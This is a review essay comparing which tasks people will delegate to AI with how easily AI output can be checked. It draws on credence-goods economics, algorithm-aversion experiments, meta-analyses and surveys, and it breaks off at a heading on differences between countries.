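# Where people will delegate to AI, and where its work can be checked

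## What is being compared when delegation is set against checking?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems answer questions, write text and, as agents, carry out multi-step tasks such as finding and paying for a flight. People delegate some of these tasks more readily than others, and some are much easier to check than others. Researchers have mostly studied these two patterns separately. Comparing them takes some care with definitions, because delegating work feels much the same whether or not one could check it.

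Suppose Ruth gives an AI three jobs. First, it books her a flight. She checks the date, airport and price on the confirmation against what she asked for, which takes less than a minute. Second, it translates her letter to a cousin in Budapest into Hungarian. The page looks tidy, but Ruth can't read Hungarian, so she has no idea whether it says what she wrote. Third, it suggests how much to save for her pension each month and which funds to put the money in. She will learn how the plan turned out when she retires in thirty years, when it will be too late to choose another.

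### Delegating and taking advice

Delegation means letting an AI do a task or settle a question and using its output without redoing the work. Ruth delegated the flight and the letter. The pension is less clear. If she looks up the funds' fees and compares the plan with what her employer offers, she has taken advice and made the decision herself. If she signs without doing this, the AI has settled the question, even though its output was phrased as a suggestion.

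Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, call delegating an entire task "a different act from taking advice", since the system may also plan and act for the user. People seem to treat the two differently. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, introduced 121 people in the US and UK to three AI advisors, then asked which, if any, they would use in new, hypothetical tasks. Participants turned down all three in 12% of choices when the advisor's role was to give advice, and in 38% when its role was to act on their behalf. The advisors were the same in both cases, which suggests that much of the reluctance comes from the role rather than the quality of the advice.

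*The social consequences of AI delegation* (Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, 2026) defines delegation differently, as adopting an AI's recommendation into a consequential decision with little verification, little comparison with alternatives or less deliberation than usual. This definition captures something important about the pension case, but it makes weak scrutiny part of delegation. Measuring how often people check delegated work requires treating the two separately, because someone can delegate a task and then check it, as Ruth did with the flight.

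### Saying and doing

Willingness to delegate is how much of a task people say they would hand over. How much they actually hand over is a separate quantity, and much less is known about it. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno note that most of the studies they draw on measure intentions, adoption or self-reported use, and few observe people relying on AI in decisions that matter.

The tasks workers say they want to delegate to AI can differ greatly from the tasks people actually use it for. In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) asked 1,500 US workers how much they would like an AI to take over particular tasks in their own jobs. The ten occupations with the strongest average wish for automation accounted for only 1.26% of use of the chatbot Claude.ai in the winter of 2024–25. The workers' answers would not have predicted this usage, though part of the gap probably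 reflects who took up one product early, as the researchers suggest, and a small occupation would show up rarely in any case.

What people delegate can also differ from what they say they would delegate. In surveys, people usually give risk as a reason to hold back. Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues (2026), in *Delegating or Doing?*, watched 73 students do sixteen small jobs in a web application, such as creating a post or deleting a user. Some students had only the ordinary menus, and the others could also ask an AI assistant to do the job. The researchers found no significant link between the type of operation and delegation, although a deletion is harder to undo than a search. Differences between participants accounted for about half the variation in use of the assistant. The students were handling a test system's data, so a wrong deletion did them little harm, and the result may not carry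 over to their own bank accounts.

### Checking, and who does it

Verification, or checking, means finding out whether a given output is correct or good enough. Delegation saves effort only where this can be done without redoing the work. Ruth can confirm a flight without repeating the search, but to be sure it was the cheapest, she would have to repeat some of it.

Checkability is how cheaply, quickly and reliably a particular person or institution can verify an output. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) uses a similar notion, the difficulty and cost of validating an outcome, but lists it as a characteristic of the task, alongside complexity and duration. Checkability does depend partly on the task, since a claim that a computer can test is easier to check than a forecast, but much of it depends on the checker, as is clear in the case of the letter to Budapest.

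Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, put 73 English speakers with little or no Spanish in roughly Ruth's position. Each saw twenty English sentences about COVID-19 with Spanish machine translations and decided whether each translation was safe to pass to a Spanish-speaking neighbour. Half the translations were safe to share. Participants recognised good translations more reliably than they caught faulty ones, though catching faulty ones matters more for safety. Help in English improved their decisions. One group saw the Spanish translated back into English. Another saw a table of questions about the text, answered once from the original and once from the back-translation, and was right about 77% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Highlighting suspected errors in the Spanish did not significantly improve accuracy. So Ruth could check her letter to some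 extent, but even with the best of these aids she would misjudge nearly one sentence in four.

Her cousin is better placed to spot errors. In *Context-Aware Monolingual Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (2025), evaluators reported 333 errors, and the researchers judged that a reader could identify 325 of them from the translation alone. That count leaves out errors nobody reported, and an ordinary reader would probably do worse. Earlier work reviewed in *Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (2025) found that clumsy wording lowers people's trust in a translation more than a change of meaning does. Both cousins may therefore miss a wrong date in a letter written in perfect Hungarian.

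Expertise makes a check faster, though it may not make it cheaper. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, a theoretical paper on the economy under very capable AI, write the cost of verifying a task as

cost to verify = w × t / S

where S is the checker's experience, t is how long the truth about the outcome takes to come out, and w is the wage that such experience commands. Experience appears twice, once openly in S and once inside w. A checker with double the experience needs half the time, but if she charges three times as much, the check costs one and a half times what it did before. This is a modelling assumption and not a measurement, but it does capture why a second opinion from a good lawyer is both the best check on a contract and one that few people buy.

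Advice on working with AI often assumes that the person checking the work is competent to judge it. Weiss (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, recommends reviewing at least a sample of delegated output, because a person who offloads a task loses sight of how the output was produced. He also says that his recommendations assume a domain expert who can judge quality, and do not directly apply to novices such as Ruth, who could review every line of the Hungarian and still not be able to judge it.

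Oversight capacity is the total amount of AI work that users, experts and institutions can verify in a given time. Catalini and colleagues call something very close to this "human verification bandwidth" and expect it to limit how much of AI's output an economy can put to good use. The number of checkers is a poor measure of this capacity. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, define the capacity they study as the ability to detect a specified error when the usual automated checker is missing, and point out that a reviewer's presence in a process diagram does not establish that ability. They also report that at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, submissions rose by about 60% between 2024 and 2025 and the list of reviewers more than doubled. The number of area chairs, who weigh the reviewers' reports and help decide which papers to accept,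 grew by only 32%, so each chair's load rose from 11.6 papers to 14.1. Although this example concerns conference papers and not AI output as such, oversight capacity also depends on the scarcest kind of checker.

### Search, experience and credence goods

Economists studied this problem long before AI, in markets such as car repair and medicine. In 1970 Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods, whose quality a buyer can judge before buying, from experience goods, whose quality the buyer can judge only afterwards. *The Economics of Credence Goods*, by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, gives clothes as an example of a search good and wine as an example of an experience good. Darby and Karni's *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973) added credence goods, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after receiving them, or can judge only at considerable expense. Removing an appendix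 is an example, because its value depends on whether the organ was diseased, and the patient never sees the organ.

In their review *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) trace the problem to buyers not knowing what they need. A motorist whose car runs again cannot tell whether a small adjustment would have worked as well as the new engine. They repeat the old advice to ask the mechanic for the replaced part. The part shows that the mechanic changed something, but only a customer who can read the wear on it learns whether the change was necessary. Much AI output raises the same two questions. Ruth, for example, can confirm that her pension plan adds up without learning whether it is the right plan.

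AI tasks fall into all three classes:

- A flight booking is a search good, provided the agent shows the itinerary before it pays.
- A dinner recipe is an experience good. Ruth cooks it and knows by eight o'clock.
- A pension plan is a credence good. It may look like an experience good with a very long delay, but a comfortable retirement can follow from poor advice and a rising market, and one lifetime gives her no way to separate the two. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020) list financial advisors with doctors, lawyers and car mechanics for this kind of reason.

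The same letter is a credence good for Ruth and a search good for a bilingual neighbour, who can inspect it in two minutes. Dulleck and Kerschbamer similarly observe that a patient with medical training may face no credence problem. They cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family was. Informed scrutiny plausibly explains part of the gap, though doctors' families may also differ from other people in health and habits.

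Most of this literature is about fraud and about sellers who profit from unnecessary work. The same problem can arise with an AI system that has no such motive, because Ruth can't see an error in the Hungarian whether or not it was deliberate.

### Four combinations and two mismatches

Shao and colleagues sort tasks by whether workers want them automated and whether AI can do them. Catalini and colleagues sort them by whether AI can do them cheaply and whether people can afford to verify the result. The comparison here takes willingness from the first scheme and checkability from the second. Both are matters of degree, though the cells below divide them into sharp categories.

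| | The person can check the result | The person cannot check the result |
|---|---|---|
| **Willing to hand it over** | Booking a flight | Translating a letter into an unknown language |
| **Unwilling to hand it over** | Writing up notes in a therapy journal | Changing a blood-pressure medication schedule |

The bottom row comes from an invented scene that opens Wheeler and colleagues' paper. A user approves an agent's flight booking and recipe with a tap, then hesitates when it offers to expand her journal notes and adjust her medication. She would find it hard to judge the new medication schedule, which fits her hesitation there. But she also hesitates over the journal, even though nobody can tell better than she can whether the entry is true to what she felt.

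One mismatch occurs when people delegate work that can't be checked. Errors get through, and they often harm someone other than the delegator, as a mistranslation harms the cousin. The delegator also doesn't learn from them. If Ruth never hears that the last letter went wrong, she has no reason to treat the next one differently and no grounds for choosing a better translation system. Tomašev and colleagues would add that some actions, such as sending an email or executing a trade, can't be undone, so an error may be discovered too late. Catalini and colleagues add that a company deploying agents whose work nobody can afford to verify keeps the gains, while the risk spreads to everyone else. Delegating such work can still be reasonable, since people trust surgeons on much the same terms.

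The other mismatch is checkable work that people keep for themselves. They mostly lose time, plus some quality wherever the AI would have done the job better. Because their attention is limited, doing work they could have verified at a glance also leaves them less time to check anything harder. These losses are easier to see than those from undetected errors, and usually smaller, but they are also easy to overstate. In the survey by Wheeler and colleagues, people who worried that automation would make an activity less fulfilling wanted less of it automated, and someone who enjoys planning a trip loses nothing by planning it. Keeping some of the work may even help people stay able to check the rest, because, as Gan and Gan argue, people need practice to keep recognising errors.

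## When do people prefer a machine's judgement to a person's?

How common the two mismatches are depends on what makes people willing to hand work over. Psychologists have mostly studied this by asking people to choose between a human and an algorithm, or to take advice from one or the other. In many of these experiments, the algorithm is a statistical formula much simpler than the systems Ruth uses. Some experiments show algorithm aversion, where people prefer a human's judgement even though the algorithm's is at least as good. Others show algorithm appreciation, where people give advice more weight when it is said to come from an algorithm.

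### Losing faith after seeing mistakes

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies. In the first, 361 people acted as admissions officers for a business school. They predicted the class percentile of real past students from eight facts about each, such as test scores and work experience. A statistical model made its own predictions from the same facts. Participants then chose whether to be paid for their own forecasts or the model's on ten more students, earning a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth. Choosing the model meant delegating to it rather than taking its advice, because participants had to accept all ten of its forecasts.

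The experiment randomly varied what people saw before choosing. One group chose without any practice. The others first went through fifteen practice students, seeing each student's true result alongside their own forecast, the model's forecast or both. On the ten students whose forecasts counted for pay, the model missed by 22 percentiles on average, while people missed by about 27. Yet people who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to bet on it than those who hadn't, even when they had just seen it forecast better than they did.

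The same thing happened when people ranked US states by number of airline passengers, where their error was nearly twice the model's. (In the smaller of the two airline studies, the effect was not statistically significant among those who had seen the model do better.) It also happened when people chose between the model's forecasts and another participant's, so pride in one's own judgement can't be the whole explanation.

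People seem to have judged the model's errors more harshly than larger human errors. In the first study, average confidence in the model, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 3.04 among people who had seen no forecasts and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's. Watching humans err did not reliably lower confidence in humans. High expectations of the model may be part of the reason. In one airline study, people with no experience of the task expected the model to place about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it placed only 6. They also overestimated humans, but expected less of them than of the model. Participants also thought humans were better at learning from mistakes, which would make a human's error easier to forgive.

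### Trusting an algorithm before seeing it work

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found people leaning the other way. They asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph, gave them all the same advice (163 pounds) and let them guess again. Half read that the figure was the average of earlier participants' guesses. The other half read that an algorithm had calculated it from those guesses. Both descriptions were true, and the man weighed 164 pounds. The researchers measured how far each person moved:

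weight on advice = (second guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

People gave advice an average weight of 0.45 when it came from an algorithm and 0.30 when it came from other people, where the weight is how far they moved from their first guess toward the advice, as a share of the distance. At those averages, someone who first guessed 143 pounds and was advised 163 would move to 152 if the advice came from an algorithm and to 149 if it came from other people.

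The gap was similar when people predicted the chart positions of songs (0.37 against 0.21) and how attractive a stranger would find a possible date (0.38 against 0.26). Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers to predict the dating result, and on average the researchers expected people to favour the human advice.

People relied more on the algorithm's advice than on a person's, but they still gave it too little weight. In a further experiment, participants learned that the algorithm's figure combined the estimates of 314 people. They would have done best to adopt it outright, but they gave it an average weight of 0.34.

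Professionals were harder to persuade. Logg and colleagues gave 70 US national security specialists and 301 members of the public the same forecasting questions, on subjects such as Brexit and sanctions. The specialists gave little weight to advice from any source. Their expertise, which can make people better at checking advice, seems to have made them less willing to take it. When the advice came from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than the public's.

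### How both can be true

Whether people have already seen the algorithm perform explains much of the conflict. Logg and colleagues point out that people in the 2015 studies who had not seen the model perform either preferred it or were roughly indifferent. Logg's team repeated that part of the airline task with 403 new participants, who had no record of past performance to go on. 88% bet on the algorithm over another participant's forecast, and 66% bet on it over their own. People seem to start out fairly well disposed towards algorithms and lose trust in them when they see errors.

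The difference between 88% and 66% also suggests that some apparent distrust of algorithms is people's confidence in their own judgement. The distinction between delegating and taking advice matters less here, because participants in this repeat study also delegated, and most chose the algorithm.

According to Boston University's *Algorithm Appreciation*, Castelo, Bos and Lehmann have suggested another explanation. People may accept algorithms more readily when deciding for others than for themselves. This fits some of the medical evidence below, but it doesn't explain the 2015 results well, since the would-be admissions officers were also judging other people.

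Not every user gives up on a machine that errs. Logg and colleagues cite a 1999 study by Dijkstra in which people kept agreeing with a computer's arguments after seeing it make mistakes. Dietvorst and colleagues found that a fair number of participants still chose the model after seeing it err, while others avoided it without having seen any errors. Something other than experience must affect the choice, and the task is an obvious candidate.

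### Tasks that seem to call for a person

Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019), in *Let the Machine Decide*, distinguish objective tasks, which involve measurable facts, from subjective ones, which are open to interpretation and rest more on opinion or intuition. They placed online advertisements for financial and dating advice from either a human or an algorithm. For dating advice, 2.1% of people clicked on the human's advertisement and 0.5% on the algorithm's. For financial advice, the figures were 1.8% and 1.6%. The fourfold difference for dating advice is large enough to take seriously, although people who click on an advertisement may not take the advice.

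How objective a task seems depends partly on its description. In another of their experiments, an algorithm predicted the future value of a stock index. Some participants read that stock prices depend on numerical indicators, and others read that they depend on feelings and intuition. The second group relied on the algorithm about half as much as the first. The gap nearly disappeared among people who had also read about algorithms that make music and understand emotions. Similarly, according to Boston University's *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (2020), more people clicked on the algorithm's offer in dating advertisements when the text said that studies favoured using "objective, quantifiable data" to choose a partner.

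Patients hesitate to use medical AI, even though medicine involves many measurable facts. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019), in *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*, found that people were less likely to use care when the provider was automated rather than human, and would pay less for it. They attribute this largely to "uniqueness neglect", the worry that a machine will overlook what is particular about a patient's own case. People who saw themselves as more unusual were more reluctant. The reluctance disappeared when the AI's care was presented as personalised, when the patient was somebody else, or when the AI only supported a doctor's decision.

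This leaves unclear how much people would give up to have a human. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, went back to three of the studies, in which participants compared two providers on a seven-point scale where anything above 4 favoured the AI. People leaned towards the human when an AI and a human were equally accurate, but when the AI was more accurate, average ratings ran from 4.64 to 5.97. In reply, Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2020), in *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute*, described resistance as one consideration that people weigh against others. On that reading, the two papers largely agree that patients mark an AI down for being an AI, and that a large enough advantage in accuracy makes up for it. But the experimenters supplied the accuracy rates, which a real patient often won't have and can't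 work out from a single diagnosis.

Aversion to machine judgement is strongest for moral decisions. Bigman and Gray (2018), in *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, told about 240 people that either a human driver or a computer program would make the life-and-death decisions in a new car. Participants rated how acceptable this was on a five-point scale, and the average rating was 4.33 for the human and 2.80 for the program. Later studies covered medical and military decisions and told participants the outcome. People still found the machine's decision less acceptable, even when the outcome was good. Bigman and Gray attribute this partly to a belief that machines cannot fully think or feel. Participants were judging what machines should be allowed to do in general, which may differ from what they would delegate themselves.

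### What the pooled studies find

Two meta-analyses published in 2025 combine the results of many such experiments. Both use Cohen's d, the difference between two average responses divided by the standard deviation (how widely individual responses vary). By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. Here a positive d means that people preferred the AI to the human. The gap in the driving study above was 1.60, which is very large.

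Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, pooled 442 effect sizes from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. They propose that people's preference depends on whether they think the AI is more capable than a human at the task, and whether they think the task requires treating someone as an individual. People preferred AI when it seemed more capable and personalisation seemed unnecessary (d = 0.27), and preferred humans otherwise (d = −0.50). MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) gives examples of tasks where people favour AI, such as detecting fraud and sorting large datasets, and tasks where they resist it, such as therapy, job interviews and medical diagnosis.

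The supplement to the meta-analysis breaks the result down further. These are the averages after Qin and colleagues removed eight outliers:

| | Personalisation seems unnecessary | Personalisation seems necessary |
|---|---|---|
| **AI seems more capable** | 0.27 | −0.43 |
| **AI does not seem more capable** | −0.47 | −0.36 |

When a task seemed personal, people preferred the human by about as much whether or not they thought the AI was more capable. Results also varied a lot around the averages. Even in the top left cell, the range that should contain 80% of comparable results runs from −0.14 to 0.67, so some tasks that meet both conditions would still produce mild aversion to the AI.

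Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, analysed 440 effect sizes from 76,142 people and found a small average aversion to AI (d = −0.21). Responses were more negative in transportation and public safety than in business and management. Aversion declined over the two decades covered and was close to zero in the most recent years. The decline was clearest in judgements of performance and competence. Effects were smaller in more realistic studies, which suggests that laboratory studies exaggerate people's reluctance.

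Zehnle and colleagues found that people responded most negatively to AI with a physical body, while Qin and colleagues found stronger appreciation for robots than for algorithms without a body. The findings may differ because the two teams included different studies and grouped them differently.

The age of the studies is a bigger limitation. The articles that Qin and colleagues list date from 2000 to 2022, so hardly any participants can have used a chatbot like today's. If people now think AI is more capable, the framework predicts that more tasks will have moved into the top left cell. It gives no reason to expect the same for tasks that seem personal, unless AI also comes to seem better at treating people as individuals.

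### What makes people less averse

In *Interaction Context is Key*, Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025) combined 89 effect sizes from 32 experiments on ways to reduce aversion to algorithms. The average effect was small, at 0.23 on Hedges' g, a measure similar to d. Changing the setting in which people meet the algorithm worked better than changing the algorithm or the person, with an effect of 0.55. The researchers single out two approaches for further testing: telling people how many others found the algorithm useful, and describing the task in more objective terms.

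People also accept a machine's judgement more readily when they keep some control. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) found across three studies that people would use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Bigman and Gray reduced people's aversion to machine involvement in moral decisions by limiting the machine to an advisory role.

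Most of these measures make people more willing to delegate without making the machine's work easier to check. Ruth might feel better about her translation app after learning that a million people recommend it, but most of them presumably can't read the language they are translating into either. Letting people adjust a forecast by a few points doesn't help them check whether the original forecast was right.

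Adding a doctor is different, because a doctor could catch the AI's mistakes. Andrea Bonezzi, who worked on the medical studies, advises physicians through NYU Stern to "verify and endorse" an AI's recommendations. The experiments don't show whether patients value the doctor's check or just the doctor's presence. Patients usually can't tell how carefully the doctor looked, so a cursory endorsement might reassure them as much as a careful one.

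### Is checkability one of the drivers?

Perceived objectivity comes closest to checkability, because measurable facts are often easier to verify than opinions. But a task can seem objective to someone who can't check it. Most people would probably regard translating a plain letter as fairly objective, with right and wrong answers, yet Ruth can't tell whether her Hungarian is correct. Subjective work can also be easy to check, as when she decides immediately whether she finds a joke funny.

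The advertisements for dating and financial advice show that people aren't always more willing to use an algorithm when its results are easier to check. People can usually recognise a bad match on a first date, but they may not discover bad pension advice for thirty years. If easier checking made people more open to algorithms, the algorithm should have done relatively better with dating, but it did far worse. Money and romance differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't rule out some influence from checkability. The stock index experiment is a cleaner test because the forecast was equally easy to check whichever description people had read. Changing the description still roughly halved how much they relied on the forecast. How objective a task seems can therefore affect people's willingness to use an algorithm even when the results are no easier or harder to check.

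How objective a task seems may also predict people's preference for a machine less well than the individual experiments suggest. Qin and colleagues had thirteen people rate how much logical reasoning each of 93 kinds of decision involved. Among decisions with little need for personalisation, those involving more reasoning produced mild aversion to AI (d = −0.20), and those involving less produced no clear preference (d = 0.08). One might have expected more reasoning to favour the machine, although logical reasoning is not quite the same as measurable facts.

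The two conditions in Qin and colleagues' framework don't correspond to how easily people can check the output either. People favour AI for fraud detection, although they would find it hard to know how many frauds a system had missed. They resist it for therapy, where a client can at least judge whether a reply fits her situation. Qin and colleagues also tested thirteen other possible influences, from the type of AI to a country's unemployment rate, but these did not include how easily a person could verify the output.

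People seem to prefer a judgement they feel they can follow, whether or not they actually can. Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge (2021), in *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, found that people resist medical AI partly because it seems like a black box and because they overestimate how well they understand a human doctor's reasoning. These patients may choose a doctor because they believe they can check the doctor's judgement, even though they could not check the doctor's or the AI's.

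The 2015 forecasting studies come nearest to testing how being able to check a machine's work affects delegation, because they varied whether people saw results. People who saw them were less willing to delegate, even though the results favoured the model. This feedback gave participants a short track record, but nobody in any group could check the forecasts they were about to bet on. The model also made large errors. Feedback might well make people more willing to delegate to a system that is nearly always right, and Dietvorst and colleagues expect people to accept algorithms whose predictions are close to perfect. The effect of checking probably depends on how often it reveals an error and how harshly people react to one.

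Dietvorst and colleagues also predict that people will be much more willing to use algorithms whose errors they don't see. Ruth might drop a booking agent after it sends her to the wrong airport once, but keep using a translation system that has garbled every third letter it translated without her noticing. If the laboratory pattern holds in ordinary life, people will abandon AI too quickly where they can check its work and keep using it too long where they can't, even if they never consider whether the work can be checked.

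Other experiments provide less direct evidence. Bigman and Gray's participants objected to machines making moral decisions even when they knew the outcome, so knowing the results does not remove every kind of reluctance. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, asked people to evaluate answers to objective and subjective questions about economics, and varied what they knew about the source. Participants showed no systematic preference for human answers. People may care less about the source once they can read the answer, although they may still be unable to tell whether it is right.

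To test directly whether people are more willing to delegate when they can check an AI's work, researchers could keep the task and the AI's accuracy fixed, give only some participants a way to check the output, and then ask who would give the AI the next task. Ki and colleagues varied the checking aids in their translation study but did not ask whether the aids made people more willing to use the machine again.

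## Which tasks do people say they would hand over?

In a survey, researchers can name a task and ask people how much of it they would give to an AI. This is a more direct way to ask about delegation than most of the experiments on algorithm aversion used. The answers vary by task, but they also depend heavily on how the question is worded.

### Nine areas of daily life

Wheeler and colleagues compared the widest range of everyday tasks. Between April and July 2026, they surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI before. They wrote 45 short scenarios, five for each of nine areas of life, and showed each person one randomly chosen scenario from each area. They asked people to assume an AI could do the whole task, then rate how much of it they would want the AI to do, from 0 (none) to 4 (all of it).

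| Area | Average (0 to 4) | Two of the five tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 | Booking flights and hotels, making a packing list |
| Communication | 2.37 | Translating, scheduling appointments |
| Learning | 2.26 | Practising a language, debugging code |
| Household | 2.09 | Finding recipes, checking for gas leaks |
| Personal finance | 2.07 | Cancelling unused subscriptions, tracking a budget |
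| Work | 1.96 | Preparing expense claims, reviewing job applicants |
| Medicine and physical health | 1.95 | Finding explanations for symptoms, planning workouts |
| Creative work | 1.93 | Writing stories, designing games |
| Mental health | 1.51 | Keeping a journal, finding ways to cope with stress |

Eight of the nine averages lie within half a point of each other, and the ninth, mental health, is clearly lower. Judging by the overall spread of answers, each average has a margin of error of about 0.15, so the ranking among work, medicine and creative work means very little.

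Most people wanted to share the work with AI. Across all the scenarios, 16.0% of answers were "none" and 15.0% were "the entire amount", while about half were "a moderate amount" or "a lot". People most often chose "the entire amount" for communication (25.3%) and travel (21.1%), compared with about 10% for medicine and mental health. They chose "none" 31.8% of the time for mental health tasks, compared with roughly 10% for learning and travel.

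Personal finance has almost the same average as household tasks, but opinion was divided, with the second-highest share of "none" (18.7%) and the third-highest share of "the entire amount" (17.0%). The mix of tasks may explain some of this division, since cancelling a forgotten subscription exposes much less than gathering all of one's bank accounts in one place. Each scenario had fewer than 60 answers on average, which is too few to tell whether it does.

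Two of Ruth's jobs appear among the scenarios. They belong to the two areas people were most willing to hand over, although she can check only the flight booking.

The respondents were unusually comfortable with AI. About 62% had a positive attitude to it, 88% called themselves at least moderately knowledgeable about it, and 54% used a chatbot every day. Some came from the researchers' own networks and the others from an online survey platform. They were also judging imaginary agents, so they didn't experience any mistakes or have to pay. The ranking of areas is probably more reliable than the averages, but even the ranking depends on which five tasks represent each area. Travel might have scored lower if its tasks had included a visa application instead of the packing list.

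### What goes with wanting to hand over more

Trust in the AI was the strongest predictor of how much people wanted to delegate. With other factors held constant, each extra point of trust (on a scale from 1 to 5) was associated with a delegation score 0.47 points higher. Scores were also higher among people who liked the idea of the AI taking the lead (0.20 per point), had already used AI for that task (0.16) or expected to save money (0.07 per point). They were only slightly lower among people who worried about losing fulfilment (0.08 per point).

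It isn't clear how much trust explains, because asking how far someone trusts an AI to complete a task is close to asking how much of the task they would give it, and both answers came from the same questionnaire. The factors that made no detectable difference are more informative. People were not detectably less willing to hand over a task when the result mattered more to their own long-term well-being or to people they cared about. Privacy concern had no detectable effect either. It was equally high for mental health and personal finance, yet people were willing to hand over much more of their finances. High stakes may still reduce delegation by making people trust the AI less, since that would have shown up in the analysis as an effect of trust.

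The survey had no question about whether people could tell a good result from a bad one, so it can't show whether being able to check the result affects their willingness to hand over a task.

People wanted more of the travel task automated than the work task, but the median price they would pay to have a task automated once was $5 for travel and $15 for work. They may like handing over a packing list without thinking it is worth paying much for.

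### How many ask to keep the final say?

People who wanted the AI to do at least a little of a task then described, in their own words, how it should do so. Wheeler and colleagues sorted 2,156 of these answers, often placing one answer in several categories. In 66.2% of the answers, people asked for help, suggestions or explanations. In 48.0%, they asked the AI to do the task itself. In only 8.8%, they explicitly kept a right to review, approve or override what the AI did. One person, for example, wanted an agent to find appointment times but to ask before confirming any. In 3.3%, people asked for sources, reasons or evidence that the AI had done what it was told, such as proof that it had cancelled a subscription.

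The 8.8% almost certainly understates how many people want to check. Respondents weren't prompted to mention checking, and someone who asks only for suggestions keeps the decision anyway. When asked directly how much collaboration a task would need, respondents gave an average answer of 3.24 out of 5, a little above "moderate". Still, fewer than one in eleven answers explicitly mentioned keeping authority over important decisions, which Wheeler and colleagues describe as a recurring preference. Checking doesn't seem to be the first thing people think of when they imagine handing over a task.

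The kind of help people wanted depended on the task. About 92% of answers about support in emotional distress described the AI as a helper or companion. For scheduling appointments, 77% wanted the AI to do the task for them, and 70% wanted the same for translation.

### Tasks at work

Shao and colleagues asked workers almost the same question about 844 tasks, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average answer was above the midpoint for 46.1% of tasks. Only 7% of tasks averaged 4 or higher, and only 6% averaged 2 or lower. These results fit well with the everyday survey, whose average for work would be 2.96 on the same scale.

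When workers gave a task a middling score or higher, their most common reason was to free up time for more valuable work (69%). Many also said the task was repetitive (47%). They were less keen to hand over tasks they enjoyed or thought might cost them their jobs, though both correlations were weak. Resistance was strongest in arts, design and media, where only 17.1% of tasks scored above the midpoint. Several of these workers were happy for AI to manage their projects but did not want it to create anything. People in the everyday survey were less opposed to handing over creative work, perhaps because few of them do it for a living.

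Shao and colleagues also recruited 52 AI researchers and practitioners to judge the same tasks. Workers and experts both used a five-step scale of human involvement, running from an AI that handles the task alone to one that can't function without continuous human input. Workers chose more human involvement than the experts for 47.5% of tasks and the same level for 26.9%. For the remaining quarter or so, workers chose less human involvement than the experts thought the AI needed. These tasks deserve more attention than they have received, because workers might leave an AI alone when it still needs help.

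The researchers interpret the ratings as how much involvement workers want, but the question asked how much collaboration would be *needed* to complete the task effectively. A worker who would happily hand over her expense reports could still choose a high level of collaboration because she expects the AI to get them wrong. Among workers who voiced worries about AI in their jobs, 45% doubted its accuracy or reliability, about twice as many as feared being replaced. Part of the gap between workers and experts may therefore be a disagreement about how good AI is, rather than about how much control people should keep.

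The experts agreed with one another only moderately, and they were judging the AI systems of early 2025. AI has improved a great deal since then, so they would probably now say that many of these tasks need less human involvement. We don't know whether workers have changed their minds as quickly.

Shao and colleagues observe that jobs with more routine tasks and easily verified outcomes tended to need less human involvement. That is a judgement about what AI can do, and what workers wanted matched such judgements only loosely. The correlation between how much workers wanted a task automated and how well the experts thought AI could do it was 0.17, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

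### Should AI play a role?

The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,023 US adults for *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025). Pew recruits its panel from randomly chosen home addresses, so its results represent the public far better than a survey of AI users can. Half of respondents felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, and 10% felt more excited than concerned.

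Respondents to the survey said whether AI should play a big role, a small role or no role in ten areas. Support for at least a small role was highest for forecasting the weather (74%), followed by searching for financial crimes and for fraud in benefit claims (both 70%), developing new medicines (66%) and identifying criminal suspects (61%). It was lower for providing mental health support (46%), selecting jurors (33%) and making decisions about governing the country (27%). Two-thirds wanted AI to have no role in judging whether two people could fall in love, and 73% wanted it to have no role in advising people about their faith in God.

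This order looks much like the one in the experiments, where people accepted machines for analysing data but resisted them in personal matters. But in most of these areas, respondents have no task of their own to delegate. Ruth might approve of AI in weather forecasting, but the weather service decides whether to use it, and her approval neither saves her any work nor exposes her to a new risk that she has chosen. A "small role" could also mean that a human meteorologist redoes everything the AI produces.

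When a question uses the word "should", people may also answer with what they think is right for everyone rather than what they would do themselves. Someone could think that AI should not give religious advice and still ask a chatbot to explain a psalm. Someone else could want AI to search for financial crimes but refuse to show it her own bank statements.

Another question in the Pew survey comes closer to delegation. It asked how much people would let AI assist with their own day-to-day tasks and activities. At least a little was acceptable to 73%, but only 13% would let it assist a lot. In the everyday survey by Wheeler and colleagues, about 41% of answers were "a lot" or "the entire amount". The people in that survey liked AI more, and they were thinking of one particular task that they had to assume the AI could do. Either difference could explain much of the gap.

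### Differences between countries

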